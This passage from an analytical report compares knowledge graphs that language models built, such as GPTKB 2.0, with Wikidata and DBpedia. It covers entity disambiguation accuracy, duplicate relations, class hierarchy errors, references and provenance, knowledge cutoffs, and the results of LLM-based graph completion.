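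Hu and colleagues also built a smaller graph, of 2.3 million triples, without the second decision. They checked 100 mentions that the program had rightly merged with an existing entity, and in 22 cases the graph contained another duplicate of that entity. Of 100 mentions that should have become new entities, the program had wrongly merged five. They suggest that the second decision could have caught these five, but that stage only receives mentions the model has judged to be new, so it cannot directly undo a wrong merge.

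The program also has to avoid handling two mentions of the same new entity at once. Before each batch, it groups the waiting names by similarity and takes the earliest name from each group. "Munich, Germany", described as the place where BMW began, would probably be grouped with "Munich", described as a major city in Europe, so one would wait until the other had an entry. A name that has already been through more than 50 decisions is exempt, because the graph almost certainly contains the entity by then. In a check of 100 pairs handled together under this rule, the right candidate was on the list every time.

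The program also reuses old answers. If the same relation and object have come up more than 50 times and always led to the same entity, it links the next mention without calling the model. Hu and colleagues checked 100 of these links, and all were correct.

### How often are the decisions right?

The team checked 100 cases of each kind by hand. The last column shows Wilson intervals.

| Decision | What the team checked | Correct | Range |
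|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, same name | Is this the same "Munich"? | 98% | 93–99% |
| Merge, different names | Is "MBTA" the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority? | 91% | 84–95% |
| Split, same name | Are these two entities called "Brother Jack" different? | 100% | 96–100% |
| Split, different names | Is there no duplicate among the 20 most similar names? | 95% | 89–98% |

The two entities called Brother Jack are a jazz album by the organist Jack McDuff and a character in Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. The program wrongly merged Eleonora Gonzaga, the duchess of Urbino, with the later empress of the same name. It also merged GSettings, which Linux programs use to read and save their settings, with dconf, the system that usually stores them.

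The 95 percent is probably slightly too high, because the check would miss a duplicate with a very different name, such as "The Big Apple" for New York City. The program got that one right, using a triple that contrasts it with the Emerald City. Hu and colleagues also report 94.5 percent for all merges, but that averages two samples of equal size. The true figure depends on the share of the graph's merges that involve different names, where errors are more common.

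Wrongly merging two names can also lead to more wrong merges, because the wrong name stays on the entity's list of names and may match later mentions. On the graph's website, Hu and colleagues list the entities with the most names. The United States has 128, which is plausible because people refer to the country in many ways. "Minister of Defence" has 77, and some may belong to ministers in different countries.

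Disambiguation makes the most difference when a query counts things. If names serve as identifiers, the data behind GPTKB 2.0 lists 365 members of the eurozone. Disambiguation reduces this to 30, while the actual number is 21.

### Why are there still 207,633 relations?

GPTKB 2.0 merges relations and classes as it builds the graph, using a single decision for each because these names are rarely ambiguous. In the hand checks, 89 percent of merges and 91 percent of splits were correct for relations, and 87 and 94 percent for classes. Accuracy was lower for both than for entities.

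GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) lists 12,783 distinct properties, Wikidata's term for relations, in a copy of Wikidata from November 2025. GPTKB 2.0 has about 16 times as many relations as Wikidata but about a fortieth as many facts. Wikidata's set is small because its editors discuss each proposed relation before anyone creates it.

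Duplicates explain only part of the excess, since most of the splits were correct. Many relation names contain part of the fact. The triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km) connects two cities and a distance, but a triple has room for only two things besides the relation, so the model put Dresden into the relation's name. Another such relation is "adjacentTimeZoneWest". In Wikidata, an editor could add the second city as a qualifier.

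Relations that include an entity's name make the graph harder to query. Someone looking for all cities within 100 km of Dresden can use "distanceToDresden", but the same search for Leipzig needs a different relation, which may not exist. Dresden's own entry may also have no link to these facts, because its name is only part of a relation.

### Do the facts agree with each other?

If a graph contains the triple (A, spouse, B), it should also contain (B, spouse, A). In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples (2.5 percent) had such a counterpart. Ghosh and colleagues found counterparts for 16 percent of spouse triples in v1.5 and for 23 percent of sibling triples, the highest share among the common two-way relations. Inverse relations have the same gap. In the first GPTKB, only 6,000 of 61,000 triples that give a company's parent company had a matching "subsidiary" triple.

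Hu and colleagues connect the missing spouse triples with a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn that B is A from text stating that A is B. When researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 missing spouses, it rarely gave the right name. Inconsistent names for the same person probably add to the problem. For example, a triple that gives Vannevar Bush's wife as "Phoebe Davis" doesn't match the one in her own entry, which is titled "Phoebe Clara Davis".

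A program could add the missing triples by applying the rule that marriage is mutual, without using a model. It would also copy every invented marriage and mistaken identity, so the rule works best after the graph's entities have been correctly identified. Wikidata doesn't add such facts automatically either. Its software warns editors when the reverse of some kinds of statement is missing, according to *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024). The paper gives no figure for spouses, so it isn't clear how much more complete Wikidata is for them.

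Ghosh and colleagues also looked for type clashes in v1.5 and found more than 4,000 family triples that relate a fictional character to a real person, or the reverse. For example, Alexander Hamilton, the character in the musical *Hamilton*, is linked to the historical Eliza Hamilton as his spouse, because the model described the better-known Eliza. The objects of the relation "children" are sometimes names and sometimes numbers, so a query can't reliably list or count everyone's children. Descriptions should prevent many of the clashes between fiction and history in GPTKB 2.0, but there is no comparable count for that graph.

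Ghosh and colleagues estimate that at least 2 percent of the entities in GPTKB v1.5 are duplicates. They counted 112,000 subjects whose triples give another name that is also an entity. This count includes only the duplicates recorded in the model's own triples. The true share is probably much higher, because more than a third of the names in the GPTKB 2.0 run were extra names.

### The first GPTKB's class hierarchy

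The model produced classes one at a time, so the team built a hierarchy from them. They had the model write the top levels and score every class by how general it is. A program then took the classes from most to least general and moved each one down the hierarchy until no lower class would contain it. The model inserted the class there, adding classes in between if necessary.

Llama 3.1 70B judged 64 percent of the resulting links to be correct. In a separate test, it chose between the existing parent class and the alternatives at the same level, and picked the existing parent in 70 percent of cases. So for at least 6 percent of the links, the parent was the best choice available but still wrong, which suggests that the hierarchy lacked a suitable class. Hu and colleagues add that the structure has problems over longer distances that are hard to measure. The method for GPTKB 2.0 merges classes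 but doesn't arrange them in a hierarchy, so a search for buildings won't automatically include churches.

### Wrong types in DBpedia

DBpedia has a hierarchy of only 778 classes, designed by people, but it often puts entities in the wrong one. In the 2016-10 release, Canada is classed as a place, a populated place, a country and a musical artist. Yao and Barbosa estimated from 600 entities that 27 percent of broad types were wrong, give or take about 3.6 points. They consider this a lower limit, because an entity with the wrong broad type can't have the right narrow one.

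Among narrow types, the error rate was 73 percent for programming languages but below 15 percent for mayors and governors. Yao and Barbosa attribute the errors to imperfect extraction rules and to the hierarchy, where some classes overlap, have ambiguous names or are in the wrong place.

The 27 percent error rate probably doesn't apply to DBpedia as a whole. The 600 entities seem to come from a set balanced by type, so small groups count about as much as very large ones. If DBpedia labels people more accurately than rarer types of entity, its overall error rate would be lower. The release is also ten years old, and a newer one could give a different result.

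### Wikidata's class hierarchy

Wikidata's class hierarchy has grown without an overall plan. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (Peng, Bonald and Alam, 2024) reports that in a copy from March 2024, the links led upward from "city" to "spatial entity", "geometric object" and then "mathematical object". Each link may have seemed sensible to the editor who added it, but together they class Paris as a mathematical object. The paper also reports loops, such as one in which "axiom" is a subclass of "first principle", which is a subclass of "principle", which is a subclass of "axiom".

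Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, counted the same kinds of fault in a copy from May 2026:

| Wikidata's class hierarchy | March 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Levels | 20 | 22 |
| Circles | 35 | 36 |
| Redundant links | 500,000 | 511,000 |
| Average number of paths from an entity to the top | 37 | 75 |

A link is redundant if a longer path already connects the same two classes. The two studies may have counted paths differently, but the table shows no sign that the hierarchy is getting simpler, even though a group of volunteers has been working on it since 2023. In May 2026, "film" was still an indirect subclass of "condition", several levels below it. About 93 percent of the classes had no instances.

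Patel-Schneider and Doğan studied errors in the levels of Wikidata's classes. The class "human" should contain people, who are not classes themselves. "Profession" is one level higher because it contains classes such as "scientist". In June 2024, several people in Wikidata were instances of themselves, which made the level of "human" impossible to determine. The researchers found 120 items that were instances of themselves, directly or through a subclass. This is correct for seven of them, which are very general classes such as "entity". The other 113 were mistakes, and they affected 1,171 classes.

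They removed these 113 loops by hand and made a few dozen other corrections. The number of classes with six or more levels below them, nearly all of which must be errors, fell from 1,413 to 722, though other editors' changes in the same weeks may have contributed. Among the remaining errors, 591 items were recorded as instances of individual people. For example, "Bennifer", the nickname for Jennifer Lopez and Ben Affleck as a couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez. A single wrong link, on an item about people named in ogham, an early Irish script, caused 538 of the 591 errors.

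Doğan and Patel-Schneider found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They looked for entities and classes that belong to two classes that cannot overlap, such as "abstract entity" and "concrete object", and counted about 10 million cases. Nearly all of these follow from errors higher up the hierarchy, and the researchers traced them to 14,480 classes. About three-quarters of those classes were related to "gene", which editors had used both for a sequence of information and for a physical molecule. The researchers estimated that changing that one item would resolve more than 10,000 of the 14,480, but they had not yet made the change when they published.

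Zhao and Takeda applied a stricter test to six subject areas, drawing five samples of 100 entities from each. In most areas at least 40 percent of the entities broke the test's rules, and in fields such as genetics and geography between 80 and nearly 100 percent did. Not every violation is an error. Under the rules, something that is a subclass of one thing can't also be an instance of another, unless the second is an abstract class of classes. Hydrogen breaks this rule because Wikidata has it as an instance of "chemical element" and a subclass of "energetic material", though both links make sense from different points of view. Zhao and Takeda accept that some deviations are harmless and that redundant links can be useful as shortcuts.

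None of these studies reports what share of Wikidata's subclass links are correct, so there is no figure to compare with the 64 percent for the first GPTKB. A researcher could compare the two by having the same judge check a few hundred random links from each hierarchy. The sample would have to leave out genes and proteins, or count them separately, because a single mistake there can affect thousands of links.

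## Can the facts be traced to a source and kept up to date?

About three-quarters of Wikidata's statements have at least one reference, and most of the references support their statements. The triples in the GPTKB graphs have no references, and they include no facts newer than the model's training text. A model that extracts facts from documents can give a source for each one and add newer facts. But it can't correct mistakes in the documents, and it still has to work out which names refer to the same thing.

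### Dates and references on a Wikidata statement

Wikidata can attach start and end dates to a statement as qualifiers. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) gives the example of the actor George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, which lasted from 1960 to 1965. A GPTKB triple has no place for such dates, so (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst) looks the same whether the marriage is current or ended decades ago. The model can give the dates in separate triples, but nothing connects those triples to the marriage.

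In a copy of Wikidata from January 2025, Falquet and Aljalbout found qualifiers on 332 million of 1.62 billion statements, or about 20 percent. In about 180 million of these statements, the qualifier gives an author's position in a work's list of authors, and in another 33 million it gives the filter that astronomers used to measure a star's brightness. The remaining 119 million or so, about 7 percent of all statements, have qualifiers for every other purpose, including dates.

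Editors attach references in a similar way. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a single reference to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary supports both the birth and death dates of the painter Diego Velázquez. Wikidata's guidelines ask for a reference on nearly every statement, except for common knowledge (the sun is a star), facts that the subject itself proves (who wrote a book), and facts that are easy to look up, such as a book's number in a library catalogue. Wikidata also keeps the earlier versions of each item, so a user can see who changed a value and when.

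DBpedia gives a source for each entity but not for each fact, as Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill note in *RQSS*, a study of Wikidata's references. The source is normally the Wikipedia article, so a reader has to find the value there and check whether it has a footnote.

### How good are Wikidata's references?

Amaral and colleagues took a random fifth of Wikidata, 196 million statements, and found that 77 percent had at least one reference. Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues give 73 percent for August 2022, from a statistics page that they say later stopped producing sensible figures. *Reference statistics in Wikidata topical subsets*, which compares copies from 2016 and 2021, gives about 68 percent. In 2026 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, began work on a monthly measure of reference completeness. According to the project's tracking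 page on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, the measure will count only relations that require a reference.

A reference is useful only if it supports the statement. Amaral and colleagues tested this on 2,310 references, 385 in each of six languages. A program checked the references with machine-readable sources, and crowd workers judged most of the others, with five workers per reference. Overall, 92 percent of the references supported their statements, and the share was around 90 percent in every language.

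Fewer references, 67 percent, came from an authoritative source. The researchers used Wikipedia's definition of a reliable source, which excludes Wikipedia itself. The share was 95 percent for Dutch references, many of which point to museums and archives, and 91 percent for English ones. It was only 52 percent for Japanese references, because 41 percent of them point to Wikipedia. The 67 percent figure weights each language equally, but most of Wikidata's references lead to English pages, so the share for Wikidata as a whole is probably higher.

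References that only name a work, without a web address or catalogue number, supported the statement in only 26 percent of cases, partly because people could not find the passage. But more than 90 percent of references have an address or identifier that leads to a source.

Together, these figures suggest that about 71 percent of Wikidata's statements (0.77 × 0.92) have a reference that supports them. The estimate is rough because the study sampled references, not statements, and one reference can support many statements. For example, over 1.5 million statements cite a single paper on an astronomical catalogue. The remaining 29 percent of statements are not necessarily wrong, and a supported statement can be false if its source is wrong.

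The references are also concentrated in science. Amaral and colleagues found that 38 percent of the web addresses in references lead to one biology data site. In *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*, Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres counted 29.6 million uses of identifiers from PubMed, an index of medical literature, in data from September 2022. They suspect that a bot added many of them. The share of statements with a reference could therefore be quite different for people, films and companies, the most common classes in GPTKB v1.5.

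Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues give Wikidata's references an average score of 0.58 out of 1. This isn't directly comparable with the 92 percent figure because it combines 34 automatic measures. Some of these have little to do with whether a source supports a fact, such as the share of linked sites that use an encrypted connection and the share that publish a licence.

### GPTKB 2.0 records how it was built

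GPTKB 2.0 records how a program arrived at each fact, but it doesn't give sources that support the facts. Hu and colleagues write that the graph has no references or provenance for individual triples, but in their paper on the graph's website they write that every fact carries provenance. "Provenance" means a supporting source in the first statement and the program's record in the second.

On the website, a user can follow the path from Vannevar Bush to any entity and see how the program decided what each name refers to. The page for Hyde Park in London, for example, lists the other places called Hyde Park that the model compared it with. If a fact about one park ends up on another's page, this record helps users find the decision that put it there.

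A record of how a triple was made doesn't help with a fact that the model got wrong, because the record goes back only to the model's own answer. Giordano and colleagues give an example from a graph about San Francisco that they built with the model GPT-6 Luna. One triple places the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a skyscraper, near its base, when they are near the top. The tool stores every decision it made about the building's name, but finding the mistake requires checking the building itself. A false triple has just as complete a record as a true one, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they call such a record "itself evidence of trustworthiness".

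GPTKB 2.0 doesn't store sources for its triples, but sources exist for most of them, since an LLM judge found web pages that supported 93 percent of a sample. Hu and colleagues consider adding references afterwards possible but difficult at this scale. At a hypothetical one cent per triple for searching and reading, it would cost $384,000, about 55 times what OpenAI charged for building the graph.

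A page found this way shows that somebody else has stated the fact, but not where the model learned it. Wikidata's references have the same limitation, since an editor can add a reference years after the statement was made. This matters little to a reader who only wants to check a fact, but a great deal to anyone who counts the model as a separate source.

### Does agreement with Wikipedia or Wikidata confirm a fact?

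Wikidata's data is free for anyone to reuse, as Amaral and colleagues note, so AI companies can train their models on it. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, but the image file names in GPTKB v1.5 strongly suggest that it includes Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues counted about 120,000 triples with these names as objects in the ten relations where they are most common, including 37,338 for logos, 33,717 for cover art and 32,443 for signatures.

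People rarely mention image file names when they write about a company or a painter, but editors enter them in Wikipedia infoboxes and Wikidata statements. GPT-4.1 most likely produced such names because its training text included one or both of these sources, or copies of them. It may also have invented some names that follow the usual pattern. Checking the names against Wikimedia Commons, the image library that both projects use, would show how many of the files exist.

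*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) uses Wikidata to check 76 facts that GPT-4.1 stated about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War, and calls the method objective. It is objective in that anyone can repeat it and get the same result. But if a model learned a fact from Wikidata, finding it there confirms only that the model remembered it correctly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Wikidata and a model each get 90 percent of facts right, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in five.

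- **If they are independent,** both are right in 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and agree on a wrong answer in 0.2 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2). When they agree, they are right 99.8 percent of the time.
- **If the model learned every fact from Wikidata,** they always agree, and they are right 90 percent of the time. Their agreement adds nothing.
- **If the model learned half of the facts from Wikidata,** they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree.

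The curated graphs are not independent of one another either. Wikidata supplies data for Wikipedia's infoboxes, DBpedia extracts its facts from infoboxes, and bots have imported facts from Wikipedia into Wikidata. Amaral and colleagues found that over 700,000 Wikidata statements shared one reference, to an import from the Wikipedia in Cebuano (a language of the Philippines). A single editor's mistake could therefore appear in Wikipedia, Wikidata, DBpedia and a model's answers, and look like four sources in agreement.

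To reduce this problem, Saeed and Razniewski blocked Wikipedia and its copies in one of their checks of LLMpedia. They also searched only for the subject's name, because including the claim might have turned up pages repeating the same mistake. The remaining pages could still have taken their facts from Wikipedia, so the evidence is more independent, but not completely.

Saeed and Razniewski also measured how similar the wording of LLMpedia's articles is to Wikipedia's and found a score of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study found 0.46 to 0.49 for Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generated with its own models. The lower score suggests that LLMpedia doesn't reproduce Wikipedia's text as closely. The score doesn't show where the facts came from, because a model can express a fact from Wikipedia in entirely different words.

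### Where the facts stop

A language model's training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. To see the effect on v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues collected 2.7 million triples that give a date or a year. Among those dated 1980 or later, the number peaks at 2020 and drops sharply around June 2024, the cutoff OpenAI gives for GPT-4.1. Of the graph's 232 death dates in 2024, fewer than 20 fall in June or later.

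The peak at 2020 suggests that the graph becomes sparse well before the cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so in June 2024 there was probably less text about 2023 than there is now. A user who knows only the cutoff date would therefore overestimate how well the graph covers the few years before it.

Dated facts show how old they are, but many facts that change, such as a company's chief executive or a footballer's club, have no date. One of v1.5's relations is "currentRepresentative", but a reader can't tell what date "current" refers to. The answer may be older than the model's training cutoff, because a model can repeat what most of its training text stated and miss a recent change.

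### What an update takes

Hu and colleagues say GPTKB 2.0 could be updated by running the whole procedure again with a newer model or by building a program that finds and replaces outdated facts. A second run like the first would take about 70 days and cost about $7,000 in fees. That is affordable, but the new graph would be hard to compare with the old one, because even with the same model, two runs on ancient Babylon had only about half of their entities in common. If a triple is missing from the new graph, the fact may have changed, or the model may not have stated it this time.

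A second run would also break links from other datasets. The program assigns identifiers to entities as it runs, so Munich, which is E21335 in GPTKB 2.0, would almost certainly get a different one. Wikidata's identifiers stay the same when the facts change.

GPTKB Studio makes smaller updates possible, because a user can rebuild the graph of a single topic with a newer model. A user can also stop a run and resume it with a different model. But the loop prompts for each entity only once, so the new model would add entities and leave the old facts unchanged, producing a graph with two knowledge cutoffs.

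In Wikidata, an editor can correct a single value at any time, and the change is visible almost immediately. The graph has also grown steadily, from over 115 million entities in November 2024 to about 123 million in July 2026. At that rate, it gains about 800,000 entities in 70 days, half as many as GPTKB 2.0 contains. Most of these new entries don't correct existing ones, and many old entries probably go unchecked for years. Amaral and colleagues count about 24,000 active users and 300 bots for over 80 million entries at the end of 2020, or more than 3,000 entries per active user.

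Edits can also make an entry worse. *WikiWatch* (2025), a student project at the Hasso Plattner Institute, studies how the quality of Wikidata entries changes over time. Its introductory slides compare one entry in June 2024 and June 2025 and mark changes that include an added label and a birth date with the wrong month.

DBpedia's updates depend on Wikipedia's editors and on when someone runs the extraction software. The main graph is published in dated releases, so someone who moved from the December 2022 release to the June 2025 release received two and a half years of Wikipedia edits at once. Users who need newer data can use a live version. A release is much easier to update than a GPTKB graph, because the software can process the new pages the same way as the old ones, and an entity keeps its identifier as long as its article keeps its title.

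### Graphs extracted from documents

A language model can also build a graph by reading documents, so that each triple comes from a known passage. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, present a system of this kind, called TRACE-KG, for technical documents. Suppose it reads a biography that states, "From 1932 to 1938, Bush was vice-president of MIT." It would work in these steps:

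1. **Split the text.** A program divides the documents into short passages without cutting sentences in two, and stores where each passage came from. Another model can first turn figures and tables into text.
2. **Find the entities.** The language model lists the things that each passage mentions, here Bush and MIT, with a description and the words that support it.
3. **Merge duplicates.** A program groups similar mentions, such as "Bush" and "Vannevar Bush", and the model decides which to merge. The program checks that each decision is valid before applying it, then groups the mentions again. It stops when a round produces no merges, or after five rounds.
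4. **Create classes.** The model sorts the entities into classes such as "engineer" and "university", and then into broader groups.
5. **Find the relations.** The model links entities that occur in the same passage and attaches any conditions as qualifiers. The result is (Vannevar Bush, vice-president of, MIT), with the years 1932 to 1938 and the supporting sentence.
6. **Standardise the relations.** The model gives relations with the same meaning a common name. It normally keeps each individual link, because each one has its own evidence.

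Restricting each relation to a single passage makes it easy to check, but the system can then miss facts whose evidence is spread over several pages. For example, one chapter might describe a laboratory and another might name its director without repeating the laboratory's name.

*Extract, Define, Canonicalize* (2024), an earlier system by Bowen Zhang and Harold Soh, has a language model extract triples freely, write a definition of each relation, and use the definitions to merge relations that mean the same thing. Hu and colleagues point out that Zhang and Soh tested it on only 1,000 samples and did not deal with different things that share a name.

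Zhang and Soh's tests measure whether the system finds the triples that match a short text. The reference triples come from DBpedia and Wikidata, so the tests come close to a direct comparison with curated graphs, but they don't measure how much of Wikidata a graph built this way would cover or how accurate it would be.

Systems of this kind can produce much larger graphs than GPTKB. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025), by Jiaxin Bai and colleagues, extracted a graph with 5.9 billion links between more than 900 million nodes from about 50 million documents. That is more than three times the number of statements in Wikidata. The sizes are hard to compare because the nodes include events as well as things, and the same thing can appear under several names.

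Duplicates are a common weakness of these graphs. Abolhasani and colleagues report that some systems without a fixed list of relations end up with nearly as many relations as triples. GPTKB 2.0 also has excess relations, but it averages about 185 triples per relation. *KGGen* (2025) tries to remove duplicates by grouping similar names after extraction and having a model merge them. iText2KG adds documents to a graph one at a time and merges duplicates as it goes, but according to *Generative Ontology Induction* (2026), its developers acknowledge that some remain.

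Developers often test these systems by checking how many of a text's facts can be recovered from the graph, and Abolhasani and colleagues use a test of this kind. A high score means that the graph lost little of the text's information, but the text itself could still be wrong.

### What reading documents solves

A graph built from documents can link each triple to its source passage, and often to the document's date. It can also contain facts from after the model's cutoff. A program can update the graph by reading only the new documents, but it then has to decide what to do with older facts. If a new report names a different chief executive, the old triple may be out of date or may always have been wrong. Qualifiers like those in TRACE-KG help, but only if the document gives the dates.

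Some systems link a triple to its source by searching for the most similar passage after extracting the triple, or by asking the model which passage it used. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that such methods are often wrong. It proposes a stricter test: finding a small part of the text from which the model gives the same answer as it does from the whole. In the paper's tests, this was over 30 percent more accurate than the best existing method.

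Even this test can be misleading when the model already contains the fact. If a passage states only that Vannevar Bush was born in Massachusetts, a model that learned his birthplace in training might still extract "Everett", giving the same answer from a passage that doesn't support it. Separately checking whether the passage states the fact would catch this. It would also be much easier than checking a triple the model generated from memory, because the evidence is already at hand.

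Reading the documents doesn't always show which names refer to the same thing. Two reports that mention "J. Stewart" may be about one officer or two, and the reports may not contain enough information to tell. The documents themselves may also be wrong. Abolhasani and colleagues say that their controls make a graph easier to inspect but don't guarantee that it's right. If the documents are Wikipedia articles, the graph will repeat Wikipedia's mistakes, as DBpedia does.

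## Can a language model fill gaps in Wikidata or find its errors?

A language model can suggest answers for millions of the gaps in Wikidata. In a 2023 estimate for GPT-3, about one suggestion in ten was wrong, and nearly all the suggestions concerned languages, which a model can often guess from a name or title. Newer models do very well on some relations, such as which countries share a border, but still do badly on others, such as who has won an award. When models check existing statements, they are better at finding support for true ones than at identifying false ones.

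### Keeping only the confident answers

Graph completion is the task of adding missing facts to an existing graph. A program takes a subject that has no recorded object for some relation, such as a person whose native language is missing from Wikidata, and prompts a model for the object. It keeps the answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to its answer, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer.

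Suppose a model gives the native language of ten people. Seven answers are right, with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. Three are wrong, with scores of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30.

| Threshold | Answers kept | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.65 | 7 | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.88 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

The highest threshold removes every error but also three of the seven right answers. No threshold keeps all the right answers and drops all the wrong ones, because the model assigned higher confidence to one of its mistakes than to three of its correct answers.

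Researchers usually choose the threshold by testing the model on facts already in the graph, since a program can check those automatically. The threshold then works for missing facts only if they are about as easy to predict as the recorded ones.

### GPT-3 and 27 million new statements

Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, argued that earlier tests had made models look better at completion than they were. Most of those tests used popular subjects or facts already in a graph, whereas missing facts tend to be more obscure. Many also reported how often the right answer was among a model's top guesses, which doesn't limit how many wrong statements would enter the graph. People who run large graphs care a great deal about such errors. According to the paper, Google never put its automatically built graph, Knowledge Vault, into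 production, partly because it fell short of 99 percent accuracy. An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023), found that BERT did considerably worse at real completion than the LAMA test indicated.

Their own test had four steps:

1. They drew 1,000 random Wikidata facts for each relation and had three OpenAI models supply the objects. Average precision was 53 percent for GPT-3, 49 percent for GPT-4 and 28 percent for ChatGPT.
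2. They sorted GPT-3's answers by the probability of the first word or part of a word, and set a threshold for each relation at which precision on these recorded facts was high. They used only GPT-3 because OpenAI did not give access to the probabilities of the other two.
3. For the 16 relations that worked best, they counted the Wikidata subjects with no value, 46.9 million in all, and estimated how many would get an answer above the threshold.
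4. Crowd workers with web access rated 800 of the new answers on a five-point scale. The researchers counted both "correct" and "likely" as right.

They estimated that GPT-3 could add 27.2 million statements, 90 percent of them correct, for about $168,000. Here are nine of the 16 relations:

| Relation | Subjects with no value | Statements GPT-3 could add | Right in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
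| Language of a written work | 25.0 million | 18.2 million | 92% |
| Languages a person speaks | 7.1 million | 4.1 million | 92% |
| Native language | 7.9 million | 3.9 million | 82% |
| Continent | 889,000 | 551,000 | 88% |
| Citizenship | 4.6 million | 231,000 | 82% |
| Named after | 478,000 | 105,000 | 64% |
| Country of origin | 135,000 | 66,000 | 30% |
| Owner | 416,000 | 25,000 | 24% |
| Capital | 973 | 107 | 14% |

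The three language relations account for 26.2 million of the 27.2 million statements, or 96 percent. One test question was the language of a paper titled "Architecture and secondary structure of an entire HIV-1 RNA genome", which a simple language-detection program could answer from the title. Veseli and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 often inferred a person's native language from the name alone. A crowd worker who finds nothing about an obscure person with a German name may well do the same and rate "German" as likely.

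The model's statements may not be suitable for Wikidata because they come without references. Veseli and colleagues note that references are very important to Wikidata and that it generally discourages statistical inference.

The 90 percent is an average over all statements, so the relations about languages, which are large, dominate it. The plain average over the 16 relations is 74 percent. The thresholds were meant to give a precision of at least 75 percent, but they carried over badly for some relations, and only 24 percent of the new answers about owners were right. A likely reason is that a gap in Wikidata often has no answer. Many things have no recorded owner because nobody in particular owns them. Every example in the prompt had at least one object, which probably made GPT-3 less likely to leave the answer blank.

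The sample was also small, with only 50 of the 800 answers for each relation. The Wilson interval for accuracy on the language of written works is therefore 81 to 97 percent. For that relation alone, between about 0.6 million and 3.4 million statements could be wrong.

### What 90 percent precision means at this scale

At 90 percent precision, 27 million new statements would have included about 2.7 million wrong ones. That is about 0.2 percent of the 1.2 billion statements Wikidata had at the time, but the errors would not have been spread evenly. Wikidata then had 265,000 statements about native languages. GPT-3 would have added 3.9 million, of which some 690,000 would have been wrong, more than twice the number of existing statements.

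Checking all 27.2 million statements by hand, at 70 seconds each, would take about 530,000 hours, or 22 hours for each of Wikidata's roughly 24,000 active users.

Raising the threshold helps with some relations more than others. Moving from a threshold set for 90 percent precision on recorded facts to one set for 95 percent reduced the share of GPT-3's answers kept from 76 to 69 percent for the language of written works, from 70 to 22 percent for native language, and from 47 to 1 percent for languages spoken.

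Veseli and colleagues found that adding a web search result to GPT-3's prompt made it perform worse when they required high precision. When they asked for the citizenship of a Luis Alfredo López from Honduras, the search returned a page about a California truck driver with nearly the same name, and the model answered Mexico. Misleading pages made the model confident in wrong answers, and this harm outweighed the benefit of helpful pages. The study used only the top search result and a 2022 model, so the finding probably doesn't hold for current models that run several searches and compare the results.

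### The LM-KBC challenge

Since 2022, a yearly competition called LM-KBC (Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models) has given teams a list of subjects and relations and asked for the complete set of objects. The set may be empty, as it is for the countries that border Mauritius. The task is therefore closer to real knowledge graph completion than LAMA, where every question had exactly one answer. *Prompting as Probing* (2022), an entry to the first edition, used GPT-3 with prompts tailored to the task.

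The winning scores have gone up and down, mainly because the rules changed:

| Edition | Models allowed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, small models | small models such as BERT | 0.32 (winner) |
| 2023, open track | any | 0.70 (winner) |
| 2024 | up to 10 billion parameters | 0.92 (winner) |
| 2025 | only Qwen3-8B | 0.44 (winner) |
| 2026 | up to 32 billion parameters | 0.68 (third place) |

The 2023 figures come from the challenge's own website, LM-KBC's *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models*, and the 2024 ranking comes from Kalo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Preface*. Razniewski (2025) explained in his announcement of the 2025 edition that the organisers had newly banned both fine-tuning (further training for the task) and outside texts, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.44 doesn't mean that models got worse. Only the last two editions therefore test what a model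 can recall without help.

The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same six relations. The table compares the 2025 winner, as reported in *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025), with two 2026 entries. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes the third-placed system, which is built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

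| Relation | 2025 winner | Khalil and Mourad, 2026 | Bui and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Stock exchanges where a company trades | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Area | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| City of death | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Award winners | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Capacity of a venue | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

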